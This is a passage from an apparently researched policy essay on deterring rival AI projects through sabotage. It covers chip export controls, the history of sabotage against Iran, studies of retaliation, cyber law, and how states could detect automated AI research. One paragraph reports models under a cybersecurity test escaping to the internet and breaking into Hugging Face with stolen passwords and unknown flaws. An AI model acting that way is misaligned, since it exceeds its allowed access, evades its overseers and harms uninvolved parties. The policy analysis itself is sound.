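or about seven and a half months. This is a rough figure, since developers also need chips to discover better methods, but it is within the range of estimates for Stuxnet, and the United States can keep a license rule in force year after year.

### Checking where chips are

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check that exported chips have not gone to a forbidden country. One method times a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem closer than the speed of light allows.

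CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, found location checks the most practical method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than location checks did. The report concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but have serious weaknesses that have received too little attention.

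The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed requirements "potentially infeasible", but its member Nvidia privately told a congressman that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department choose inspections instead of signals. Laiba Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, so owners who knew the date could move smuggled chips beforehand.

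These checks work better in a commercial market than against a determined holdout. A secret AI project would have good reason to keep its chips offline, and an offline chip can't respond to a check. The lack of a response may alert investigators that the chip is missing, but it won't show them where it went.

### The fear of hidden switches

Some buyers wonder what else a chip can do if it can report its location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track its H20 chips or turn them off remotely. Fortune reported that Nvidia replied that its chips have no "backdoors". The regulator had no public evidence of a hidden switch. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by American experts that remote shutdown was already possible, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

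China may have had commercial reasons to raise the alarm, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data center AI chips fell to 34 percent, while Huawei's reached 28 percent, TechNode reported. Export controls and government pressure explain much of this, so it is unclear how much the suspicion contributed. But if investigators ever found a real switch, buyers in many countries, including American allies, would have reason to look for other suppliers.

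Secretly tampering with AI chips puts more at risk than tampering with centrifuge pumps did. Khan's customers were already breaking the rules and had few other suppliers. Nvidia sells similar chips to companies and governments worldwide, and a hidden fault could harm users unconnected to the target. A saboteur could limit this danger by tampering only with smuggled chips, but news of the tampering might still frighten legitimate customers.

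Tampering could also spoil a later agreement. MAIM's proponents and MIRI both want ways to verify what chips are doing, and a holdout would be reluctant to accept monitoring devices from a state that had sabotaged its hardware. An export ban leaves less suspicion and is easier to trade for a promise to accept limits, because its target knows who imposed it and can see when it ends.

### Pushing buyers toward their own chips

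Open denial still gives the target a reason to make its own chips. Chinese analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) said tighter controls could partly limit access to computing power, while Chinese demand for affordable AI services could speed the shift to domestic chips. Goujon and Reynolds estimate that, with strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 will be seventeenfold if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only fivefold if it grows quickly. Huang and others argue that it would be better to keep China dependent on American chips.

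That argument is weaker than it sounds, because China was trying to become self-sufficient anyway. A supplier also gains little from a customer's dependence if it never intends to cut off supplies. Controls may speed up China's efforts, but building an advanced chip industry takes years, which could be enough time for negotiations or safety research.

The choice is easier with other holdouts. Rhodium Group judges in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that only China has a credible path to making nearly everything in the AI supply chain itself. A smaller country that rejected a worldwide limit on AI would be closer to Libya's position in 2003 if both China and the United States refused to supply it.

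A blockade can't take back what a country has already bought, though. Chips last for years, and better methods let developers do more with the same number. A country that stockpiled chips before refusing to join an agreement could keep developing AI after its suppliers stopped selling to it.

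## Whether sabotage leads to retaliation or war

Iran endured years of malware, tampered parts and killings without going to war over them, but it did respond with cyberattacks, bombings and more enrichment. Sabotage caused a response if Iran would not have acted without it. It was only the occasion for a response if Iran's leaders already wanted to act and the attack just made their decision easier to defend.

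### How Iran responded

In August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. American officials blamed Iran for the attack and for a separate campaign that flooded the websites of American banks with traffic so that customers could not log in. That campaign began in December 2011 and became much heavier in September 2012. In 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians over it and counted 46 victims, mostly financial companies.

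A leaked 2013 memo from the US National Security Agency describes the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear program. But Western governments had also cut Iranian banks off from much of the world's financial system, which could explain why banks were the target. The closer precedent for the Aramco attack is malware that had wiped computers in Iran's own oil industry four months earlier. Stuxnet was probably one of several causes. None of these attacks killed anyone, and the United States did not respond with force.

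The killing of scientists brought a more violent response. In January 2012 a magnetic bomb attached to a car killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in Tehran. A month later the same kind of attack injured the wife of an Israeli diplomat in New Delhi, and police found a similar bomb on an Israeli embassy car in Georgia. Iran denied involvement. The choice of weapon is good evidence that the attackers were retaliating for the killings.

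Four days after Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, up from less than 5 percent, and to restrict inspections unless Iran got relief from sanctions within about two months. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy. Lawmakers had introduced the bill months earlier in response to American sanctions, so the killing gave them an opportunity to pass it more than a reason. But Joe Biden was about to take office and wanted to revive the 2015 nuclear deal, and without the killing Rouhani might have been able to hold the bill back until talks began.

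Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment is the nuclear step from these years that sabotage most likely caused. On April 11, 2021, an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges. Intelligence officials told the New York Times that restoring production could take at least nine months. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and it started that week. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said in February that the country might go to 60 percent if it needed to. But Iran had not done so, and talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear deal had opened in Vienna only five days before the explosion. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to the attack.

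Iran lost centrifuges in the attack but responded by making more dangerous material. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Sabotage also made the program harder to monitor. After an attack in June 2021 damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and some of the inspectors' cameras there, Iran removed the cameras and did not let inspectors replace them for about six months.

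Two killings in 2020 allow a rough comparison between open and deniable force. In January an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, and President Trump immediately took credit. Five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq, and more than 100 American troops suffered brain injuries. Iran's air defenses, on alert for a counterattack, then shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake and killed all 176 people on board. When Fakhrizadeh was killed in November, nobody claimed responsibility and Iran fired no missiles. The comparison suggests that deniable killing is less likely to provoke retaliation, but Soleimani was far more important to the government, and by November Iran had reason to wait for a friendlier American president.

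Denial also does little to prevent retaliation when the method reveals the sponsor. Israel never formally claimed the April 2024 air strike that killed Iranian generals at a consular building in Damascus, but few other countries could have carried it out. Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel two weeks later.

A single act of deniable sabotage is probably less likely to start a war than an open strike, but a saboteur rarely stops at one. Suppose an open strike had a 30 percent chance of starting a war and each secret operation had a 2 percent chance. The chance that at least one of 18 operations starts a war is

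1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.30

so after 18 operations the saboteur would have run the same risk as the bomber. A saboteur who can hold a program back only by attacking it repeatedly should compare the whole campaign with the air strike.

### Sabotage and the wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel went to war over Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 after at least 15 years of sabotage, and the United States joined. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in 12 days. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. This history has three possible interpretations, and different evidence would support each.

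| Reading | Evidence that would support it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage postponed war | Records of a planned strike that leaders shelved because sabotage was working | Israeli leaders wanted to strike in 2010 to 2012, and Ehud Barak gave other reasons why they did not |
| Sabotage failed to prevent war | Leaders going to war over a program that had recovered | Iran's enrichment was far more advanced in 2025 than before Stuxnet |
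| Sabotage prepared the way for war | Agents or access from earlier operations put to use in the war, or sabotage provoking the steps that the attackers later gave as their reasons | Israel used drones that its agents had smuggled into Iran, and 60 percent enrichment was a main reason for the attack |

The three readings can each be true of a different year. Sabotage may have helped Israel wait in 2008, failed to slow Iran enough by 2021, and given Israel a network of agents that made a successful attack possible in 2025.

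The evidence is strongest that sabotage can make war easier, although in Schram's models it is mainly a substitute for war. Israeli agents inside Iran made the 2025 war easier to fight by using smuggled drones against air defenses and missile launchers on its first morning. Agents who can sabotage a nuclear plant can also help an air force, and a government with such agents may find war more attractive because it expects to win with few losses.

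It is harder to say that sabotage caused the war by provoking Iran to enrich to 60 percent. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran might have enriched to that level anyway to gain leverage in the talks. Israel's opportunity to attack while Iran was weak also mattered. Netanyahu said he ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, when Israel had just crippled Hezbollah, Iran's main ally, and damaged Iran's air defenses. Minutes of Iranian meetings from before and after the April 2021 explosion would help settle whether Iran already planned to enrich further. Israeli records would show whether ministers were waiting for sabotage to work or for Hezbollah to weaken.

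If the war of June 2025 proves that sabotage failed, then the bombing in that war failed too, because another war followed only eight months later.

### The wider record

Iran is only one case, and its leaders may be unusually patient or unusually weak. The political scientist Doreen Horschig has compiled a list of states' preventive attacks on nuclear programs between 1942 and 2023. Her replication data for *Turning a Blind Eye* show an overall increase in these attacks over time. Few countries have openly admitted to using force this way, and several operations took place quietly. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* connects the use of force to the decline of the arrangements that discouraged states from seeking nuclear weapons.

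The trend is hard to interpret because the count leaves out operations that are still secret, as fast16 was in 2023. Better detection of cyberattacks could also make the increase look steeper than it was.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The first was a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. Many of the later attacks also came during wars, including those between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. Attacks made during a war cannot show whether attacking a nuclear program starts one.

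Israel's two peacetime raids on reactors, one open and one secret, did not lead to war. Israel announced its bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981, but Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate until 1991, when it fired missiles toward Israel's own reactor during the Gulf War. Syria did not retaliate after Israel secretly bombed its reactor in 2007. Secrecy may have helped in Syria's case, but a weak or distracted target might have held back either way. States also tend to attack when they expect little retaliation, so the historical record makes every method of attack look safer than it would be against a stronger target.

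### Experiments on retaliation

Unlike historical cases, experiments can keep the damage the same and change only the method of attack. In a 2019 study, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider told Americans about attacks that caused the same harm by cyber, conventional or nuclear means and asked how the United States should respond. People were considerably more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, so they were not judging the attacks by their effects alone.

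A Hoover Institution briefing (2020), which cites this study, treats such thresholds as vital to American strategy because they can keep American cyberattacks from escalating and help deter other states from launching large ones. A threshold that depends on the method of attack is useful to a saboteur, who can do a good deal of damage before the victim's public demands a violent response.

The tolerance weakens when people die. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, varied what a cyberattack did and how firmly officials had identified the attacker. Support for retaliatory air strikes rose dramatically when the attack killed Americans instead of causing economic damage. When both political parties agreed on who was responsible, support rose less, but for a wider range of responses. Quiet damage to a training run is very unlikely to kill anyone, but an attack that starts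 a fire in a data center or cuts the power to a nearby hospital could.

Schneider found similar restraint among officials and experts in strategic wargames that the US government held between 2011 and 2016. Players generally waited until conventional fighting had begun before launching cyberattacks, because they worried about escalation. They also hesitated to use force in response to cyberattacks on the United States. Their caution about launching cyberattacks is weak evidence that such attacks are safe, since it came partly from a belief that cyber weapons were dangerous.

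Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano have run surveys and simulations in which participants respond to a simulated military crisis by choosing from diplomatic, economic, military and cyber options. More often than not, those who chose cyber options did so to calm the crisis. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports similar results from crisis games and a survey of 800 Americans recruited online. About 52 percent of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred a more aggressive response. Players acting as Chinese leaders mostly wanted to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

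The 18 percent of respondents who favored escalation do not imply an 18 percent chance of it, because the chance depends on who decides. A single leader may side with the majority or the minority, but in a committee vote the 18 percent will usually lose.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) examines threats in a larger set of games, in which a total of 1,090 people played 394 games of Tantalus. Each player secretly chose an action and could change it after seeing any threats from the other players. This let the researchers see when threats succeeded, which is almost impossible in real life because a state that doesn't attack may never have meant to.

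Threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as they stopped planned conventional ones. But players made far fewer threats against cyberattacks, apparently because they thought such attacks were inevitable. Threats to respond with a cyberattack were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change their plans. So under MAIM, a country could probably deter some sabotage of its AI projects by threatening retaliation, and a rival that threatened only cyber sabotage would be using one of the weaker threats available.

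When the imagined damage is very large, people no longer agree on whether a cyberattack means war. A study in The Republic of Agora (2025) describes cyber wargames with extreme scenarios. In one, a cyberattack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands of people as China seemed about to invade Taiwan, but intelligence agencies had little confidence about who did it. In another, they were highly confident that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands. At the end of each game the researchers asked "Are we at war?" and got mixed answers, though a bombing that killed thousands would leave little doubt.

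### Leaders who fear losing everything

These experiments mostly test how people respond to damage that has already happened, whereas the argument for MAIM is about damage that leaders expect. A government that loses a training run may lose only some months and some money, but if it thinks its rival will now reach superintelligence first, it may feel that it has lost its independence. Few respondents in these surveys had to imagine a situation like this.

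Games about AI give some indication of how fear changes behavior. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have developed since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives in a race to advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that players who thought their governments were falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the frontrunner from deploying a system that would transform the world. This is more aggressive than how players usually act in games about ordinary cyber crises, and it fits the assumption that a losing state will take large risks.

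The difference could also come from the game. When a facilitator tells players that AI will transform the world, they skip a debate that real leaders would still be having. A game that lasts an afternoon also leaves no time for months of diplomacy. Real leaders might fear both superintelligence and nuclear war more than players do.

Wargames are better at revealing possible mistakes than at estimating how often leaders would go to war, because the proportion of games that end in war depends heavily on the rules, the scenario and the players. If several groups misread the same signal, officials can try to make it clearer. A more useful experiment for MAIM would give every player the same sabotaged AI project and vary how much they expected to lose if a rival finished first. If support for retaliation rose steeply with the expected loss, the restraint seen in earlier studies would be weak evidence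 of restraint in a race to superintelligence.

### How deniability changes the response

Deniability makes it easier for the victim to ignore an attack, as Carson argued about secret wars. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that states seldom answer a cyber incident with military force because cyberattacks usually do too little damage to justify it. A victim that wants to respond in cyberspace may have no suitable attack ready, since it must first find a way into a particular system.

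The victim can also retaliate deniably. A government that would hesitate to fire a missile may be willing to wipe some computers and deny it. Deniability could therefore make retaliation more common but milder, as it roughly was in the years when Iran attacked banks, an oil company and diplomats' cars while avoiding war. This is tolerable if both sides stay at that level, but much less so if each is also trying to get control of an AI that could make its next cyberattack far more damaging.

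A victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. Attackers sometimes cause such mistakes on purpose. Russian military hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted code that made the attack look North Korean.

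Predd and colleagues ran RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise four times, each time simulating a meeting of senior American national security officials responding to an AI crisis. The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. That is sensible if they blame the right party, but if they are wrong, the country retaliates against a bystander, which may retaliate in turn, while the real saboteur continues its sabotage.

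An AI model can also carry out a cyberattack that no government or criminal ordered, and the victim could mistake it for the work of a state. In July 2026, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI revealed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws, as skilled state attackers do. If a model from an American company broke into a Chinese laboratory in this way, Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that Washington had ordered it, and American officials might not know enough to persuade them otherwise.

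Sabotage can harm people in countries that have no part in the dispute. In 2017 Russian malware called NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Stuxnet also spread far beyond Iran, but its makers had written it to damage only equipment set up like that at Natanz, so it did little harm to most of the computers it infected.

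A saboteur attacking an AI project would need similar care. Large data centers often serve thousands of customers, so an attack on the cooling or power could shut down hospitals, banks and government offices in several countries. Each country would then have its own reason to investigate and expose the saboteur. Corrupting one training run would harm fewer outsiders, unless the developer failed to notice and sold the damaged model to the public.

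### When cyber sabotage counts as force

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another but allows a state to defend itself if "an armed attack occurs". Most governments and the International Court of Justice count only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. On this view, a state can suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States holds that any illegal use of force gives the victim a right of self-defense.

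The best-known attempt to apply these rules to computers is the Tallinn Manual, which experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia and published in 2013. The manual compares the scale and effects of a cyberattack with those of ordinary military force. Under the experts' minimum test, quoted in SecurityWeek, any cyber operation that harms people or damages objects is a use of force. Their leader, Michael Schmitt, told The Washington Times (2013) that they all agreed Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, was an act of force. They disagreed about whether the damage was severe enough to be an armed attack.

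If the experts were right about Stuxnet, Iran would have had a right to defend itself by force under the reading of the law that the United States applies to itself. That right would have been limited, because self-defense has to be necessary and proportionate, and Iran discovered the malware after most of the damage was done.

Governments have since come closer to agreeing on the test than on which attacks meet it. Schmitt's comparison of their statements, Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, finds that most states have not taken a detailed position. Most of the others use some version of scale and effects, with factors such as the severity and immediacy of the harm, whether the target is critical infrastructure, and whether a military was involved. Norway says that sabotaging a country's financial system could be a use of force. France goes further, saying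 that an attack causing major economic damage could be an armed attack even without physical damage. Australia, in a statement collected in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, would also consider the harm that an attacker intended or could reasonably have expected, so a failed attack could still count.

Nobody has applied these tests to the sabotage of an AI project, but they suggest roughly the following answers.

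| Act | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly corrupting training data | Doubtful, since nothing physical breaks | Unlikely, except perhaps on the French view if the losses were enormous |
| Making chips overheat until they fail | Probably, as with the centrifuges | Disputed, as with Stuxnet |
| Cutting a region's power and causing deaths | Yes | Probably |
| Firing a missile at a data center | Yes | Yes |

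The quietest methods of sabotage are the hardest to call acts of force. They may still break other rules, such as the ban on interfering in another state's internal affairs, but breaking those rules does not give the victim a right to respond with armed force.

Schmitt lists several questions that states have left open, including whether a victim may add up the effects of many small cyberattacks. The answer matters for a campaign meant to delay a program for years, because each operation might fall short of an armed attack even if together they destroyed the project. It is also unclear how early a state may act against a cyberattack it expects.

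Law probably affects how governments explain a response more than whether they respond. The legal threshold is vague enough that a victim can say the attack fell below it to avoid war, or crossed it to justify retaliation. A saboteur cannot be sure which the victim will say.

### From Iran to a nuclear rival

Iran had good reasons to hold back that had little to do with deniability. It had no nuclear weapons, its air force was old, and it could expect to lose a war with the United States. China could do far more damage in return and could retaliate at many more levels, from blocking mineral exports to disabling satellites, so it would not have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war it expected to lose.

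Nuclear weapons would also make both sides more careful. In July 2024 parcels caught fire at freight depots in Germany and Britain, and Western officials concluded that Russian military intelligence had been testing a way to start fires on aircraft. American officials privately warned Moscow of serious consequences if a plane came down, and no war followed. When the United States found Chinese hackers hidden in the computers that run American water, power and transport systems, it exposed them and tried to remove them. Nuclear powers can evidently tolerate some deniable hostile acts by one another, at least if the acts kill nobody and do not threaten their survival.

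There is no example of two nuclear-armed equals using serious sabotage against each other during a military crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that nobody has experience of cyber operations in such a crisis, and argues that academic research gives no basis for confidence that they would calm one. Most of the reassuring evidence comes from calmer times. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) warns that cyberattacks that let states release tension in peacetime could invite war in an acute crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to strike.

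One danger is that the victim cannot tell what an intruder is preparing to do. Hackers usually have to enter a network to spy on it, and the same access can let them damage it. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) considers a crisis in which the United States or China finds the other's hackers in the networks that control its nuclear weapons. The country that finds them might mistake spying for the start of an attack and strike first. The article notes that studies have found little link between cyberattacks and escalation, but most of the attacks in those studies did too little damage to make a crisis worse. This kind of mistake would be easier to make if an AI project served both civilian customers and the armed forces, because hackers who meant only to slow a training run could end up inside systems that military commanders rely on.

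In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a game with 580 players to test how cyber threats to nuclear command systems affect decisions about nuclear weapons. Some teams learned that their own command system had a cyber weakness, some learned that they had secret access to the other side's, and others had both or neither. Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but they tended to hand launch authority to lower commanders or machines, which raises the risk of an accident. Teams with secret access posed the more serious danger, because they became overconfident and attacked the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively.

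That result is a reason to worry that a country with better cyber weapons would use them for more than careful sabotage. A government with a reliable way into its rival's AI project might believe it could also disable the rival's means of retaliation. If it had misjudged either its access or its ability to disable retaliation, it would find out during a nuclear crisis.

Restraint can be hard to recognize. Michael Swaine, a specialist on China's foreign policy, helped organize a private crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants. Swaine (2026) reports in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* that the American team thought it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. In a July 2026 CSIS exercise about Chinese cyberattacks on the United States, members of Congress had to consider whether an attack was a signal or the beginning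 of a war. A saboteur who picks a mild method to show restraint can be misread in the same way, and denying the attack makes it harder to explain what the method was meant to signal.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over an AI race but acknowledges that better surveillance and cyber defenses could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. MAIM would then depend on threats to fire missiles at data centers, and no government could pass off a missile strike as an accident.

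## Whether a state could tell that a rival had crossed a red line

A state has to find a rival's AI project before sabotaging it. If the world had banned large AI projects, any such project would break the rules, so the main difficulty would be finding a holdout's project. Under MAIM, however, the great powers would all keep large data centers, and each would have to work out what the others were doing inside them.

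Deterrence also depends on whether a state can tell that a rival has crossed the line, because a threat holds the rival back only if crossing makes an attack much more likely. Suppose a government expects an 80 percent chance of attack if it fully automates AI research and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Crossing the line then raises its risk by 70 percentage points. If the other side is so bad at detecting a crossing that the chances are 50 and 40 percent, crossing raises the risk by only 10 points, and the government has little reason to hold back.

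### Four obstacles to watching a rival

In an August 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, described four problems with observing AI projects.

Outsiders can count chips and data centers, but these are a poor guide to progress. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed far less hardware than American models of similar ability. Washington might also make the opposite mistake. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might take this for a bid for superintelligence. Counting chips could still have helped in DeepSeek's case. R1 took about four times as much computing as MIRI's draft treaty would allow, so a count could have identified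 DeepSeek as a serious developer without showing how good its model would be.

Progress may also be too fast for spies to follow. A laboratory could make a breakthrough and put it to use before a rival's analysts agreed on what they were seeing.

A state would also have to watch many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some spread over several sites. He thinks China has the easier task, because security at Western companies is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. Chinese developers publish many of their models, which anyone can then examine, but this doesn't reveal what they are still working on.

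Finally, spying can itself provoke a rival. An agent who can see how far a project has come can often steal from it too, and the rival can't tell whether the agent is there to watch or to steal. The rival will probably respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information that understates its progress. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but Arnold doubts that states racing to superintelligence would do the same.

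### The preemptive spiral

Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. He imagines leaders reasoning, "If they think we're close to superintelligence, they'll attack." They conclude that they must attack first, and they know that their rival is reasoning the same way. This can happen even if neither side is close to superintelligence, as long as each believes that the other thinks it is.

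A spiral toward striking first is a familiar danger between nuclear powers whose missiles are vulnerable, because the side that strikes first can destroy the weapons that would have hit it. But sabotaging an AI project leaves the rival's hackers and missile crews still able to attack the saboteur's own project. The argument that a state must strike first to protect itself is therefore weaker for AI, unless the rival would use its AI system to carry out the attack.

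Other fears could still make both sides hurry. A state might worry that its rival was about to fix the software flaw the state planned to exploit, or to finish a project that no later attack could undo.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly good indicator gives mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of crossing the line in any year. An indicator catches 80 percent of crossings, but it also goes off in 10 percent of the years when there is no crossing. In 1,000 such years the rival would cross 50 times, and the indicator would catch 40 of those crossings. It would also go off in 95 of the other 950 years. The share of false alarms is

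95 ÷ (95 + 40) ≈ 70%

If the rival had a 30 percent chance of crossing the red line each year, only about 23 percent of alarms would be false. Alarms are more trustworthy when crossing is more likely, but a state can only guess how likely it is.

A second, equally accurate indicator helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would go off in 32 of the 50 years with a crossing and in only 9 or 10 of the years without one.

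| When the state attacks | Mistaken attacks in 1,000 years | Crossings missed, out of 50 | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first alarm | 95 | 10 | 70% |
| When both indicators agree | 9.5 | 18 | 23% |
| When both agree, but a quarter of the confirmed projects finish first | 9.5 | 26 | 28% |
| When both agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 47.5 | 18 | 60% |

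Independent indicators are hard to find. Chip purchases, new power lines and construction all increase when a country builds an ordinary cloud service, so they would tend to give false alarms together.

Waiting for the second indicator prevents about 85 mistaken attacks but misses eight more crossings. Waiting is the better policy unless a missed crossing is more than about 11 times as bad as a mistaken attack, or about five times as bad if the wait also lets a quarter of the confirmed projects finish. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might well consider a missed crossing even worse than that and attack without waiting for the second indicator. Its fear would make its threat of sabotage believable, but would also make a mistaken attack more likely.

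False alarms also add up over time. Suppose two states watch each other for five years with one such indicator each, and neither ever crosses the line. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

### Where the developers stood in 2026

MAIM's main red line is fully automated AI research. In 2026 the leading developers published a good deal about how much of their research was done by AI, but their accounts are hard to compare.

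In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The company warned that some easily collected measures, such as the amount of code its teams produced, were hard to interpret.

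EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports further figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents' success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A rival judging how automated OpenAI's research was would get a different answer depending on which task it looked at.

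A foreign intelligence analyst could have cited Google's October 2026 safety report to argue for calm and a November interview to argue for alarm. The report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. About 88 percent of Google's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. In the interview, published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article defines the term as AI systems helping scientists build their successors. By that definition, the two statements could both be true, since AI can help a lot with each model without much changing the overall pace.

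Outsiders have examined Anthropic most closely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.

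Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. In a stock market filing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Estimates of Anthropic's pace ranged from below the threshold to above it, so even a numerical threshold did not settle whether the company had crossed it.

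The evidence was ambiguous to people inside the company as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of the material Anthropic redacted has "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, pointed to internal data from OpenAI and Google. He calculated that benchmark extrapolations put the length of tasks AI can reliably complete at 33 times the length shown in OpenAI's data.

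None of this evidence shows that a company has crossed the line MAIM's proponents drew. People were still directing research at OpenAI and Google, and METR found faster research at Anthropic, not a complete handover to AI. Insiders might recognize a complete handover more easily than the partial automation they now disagree about.

Outsiders might see little difference, though. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, for security reasons. In one week, the computing it gave Astra for one kind of training fell by 59 percent, but researchers made up for about 85 percent of the drop by using more chips for other models. A satellite measuring the heat from OpenAI's data centers would probably have detected almost no change. It would probably also fail to detect when AI took over choosing the experiments from people.

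### Crossing in small steps

A state could also reach fully automated research through steps each too small to justify an attack. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis calls this "salami slicing" and expects the speedup that AI gives researchers to grow smoothly. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by about three percentage points a month between March and October, and a rival that had tolerated a rate of 46 percent would struggle to justify attacking at 49 percent.

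Inspectors could measure each of Iran's steps in enriching uranium, but AI developers can't predict how good their own next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, as Abecassis points out. A company that trains a model only to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can improve a finished model further with more training or better tools, so an inspection that finds it harmless may be out of date within months.

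In a CNAS report, Stokes similarly warns that the emergence of AGI might be "neither discrete nor observable". Stokes wants the United States to develop a better way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. This would help detect gradual progress, but someone would still have to decide how much progress crossed a red line.

### Replies from MAIM's supporters

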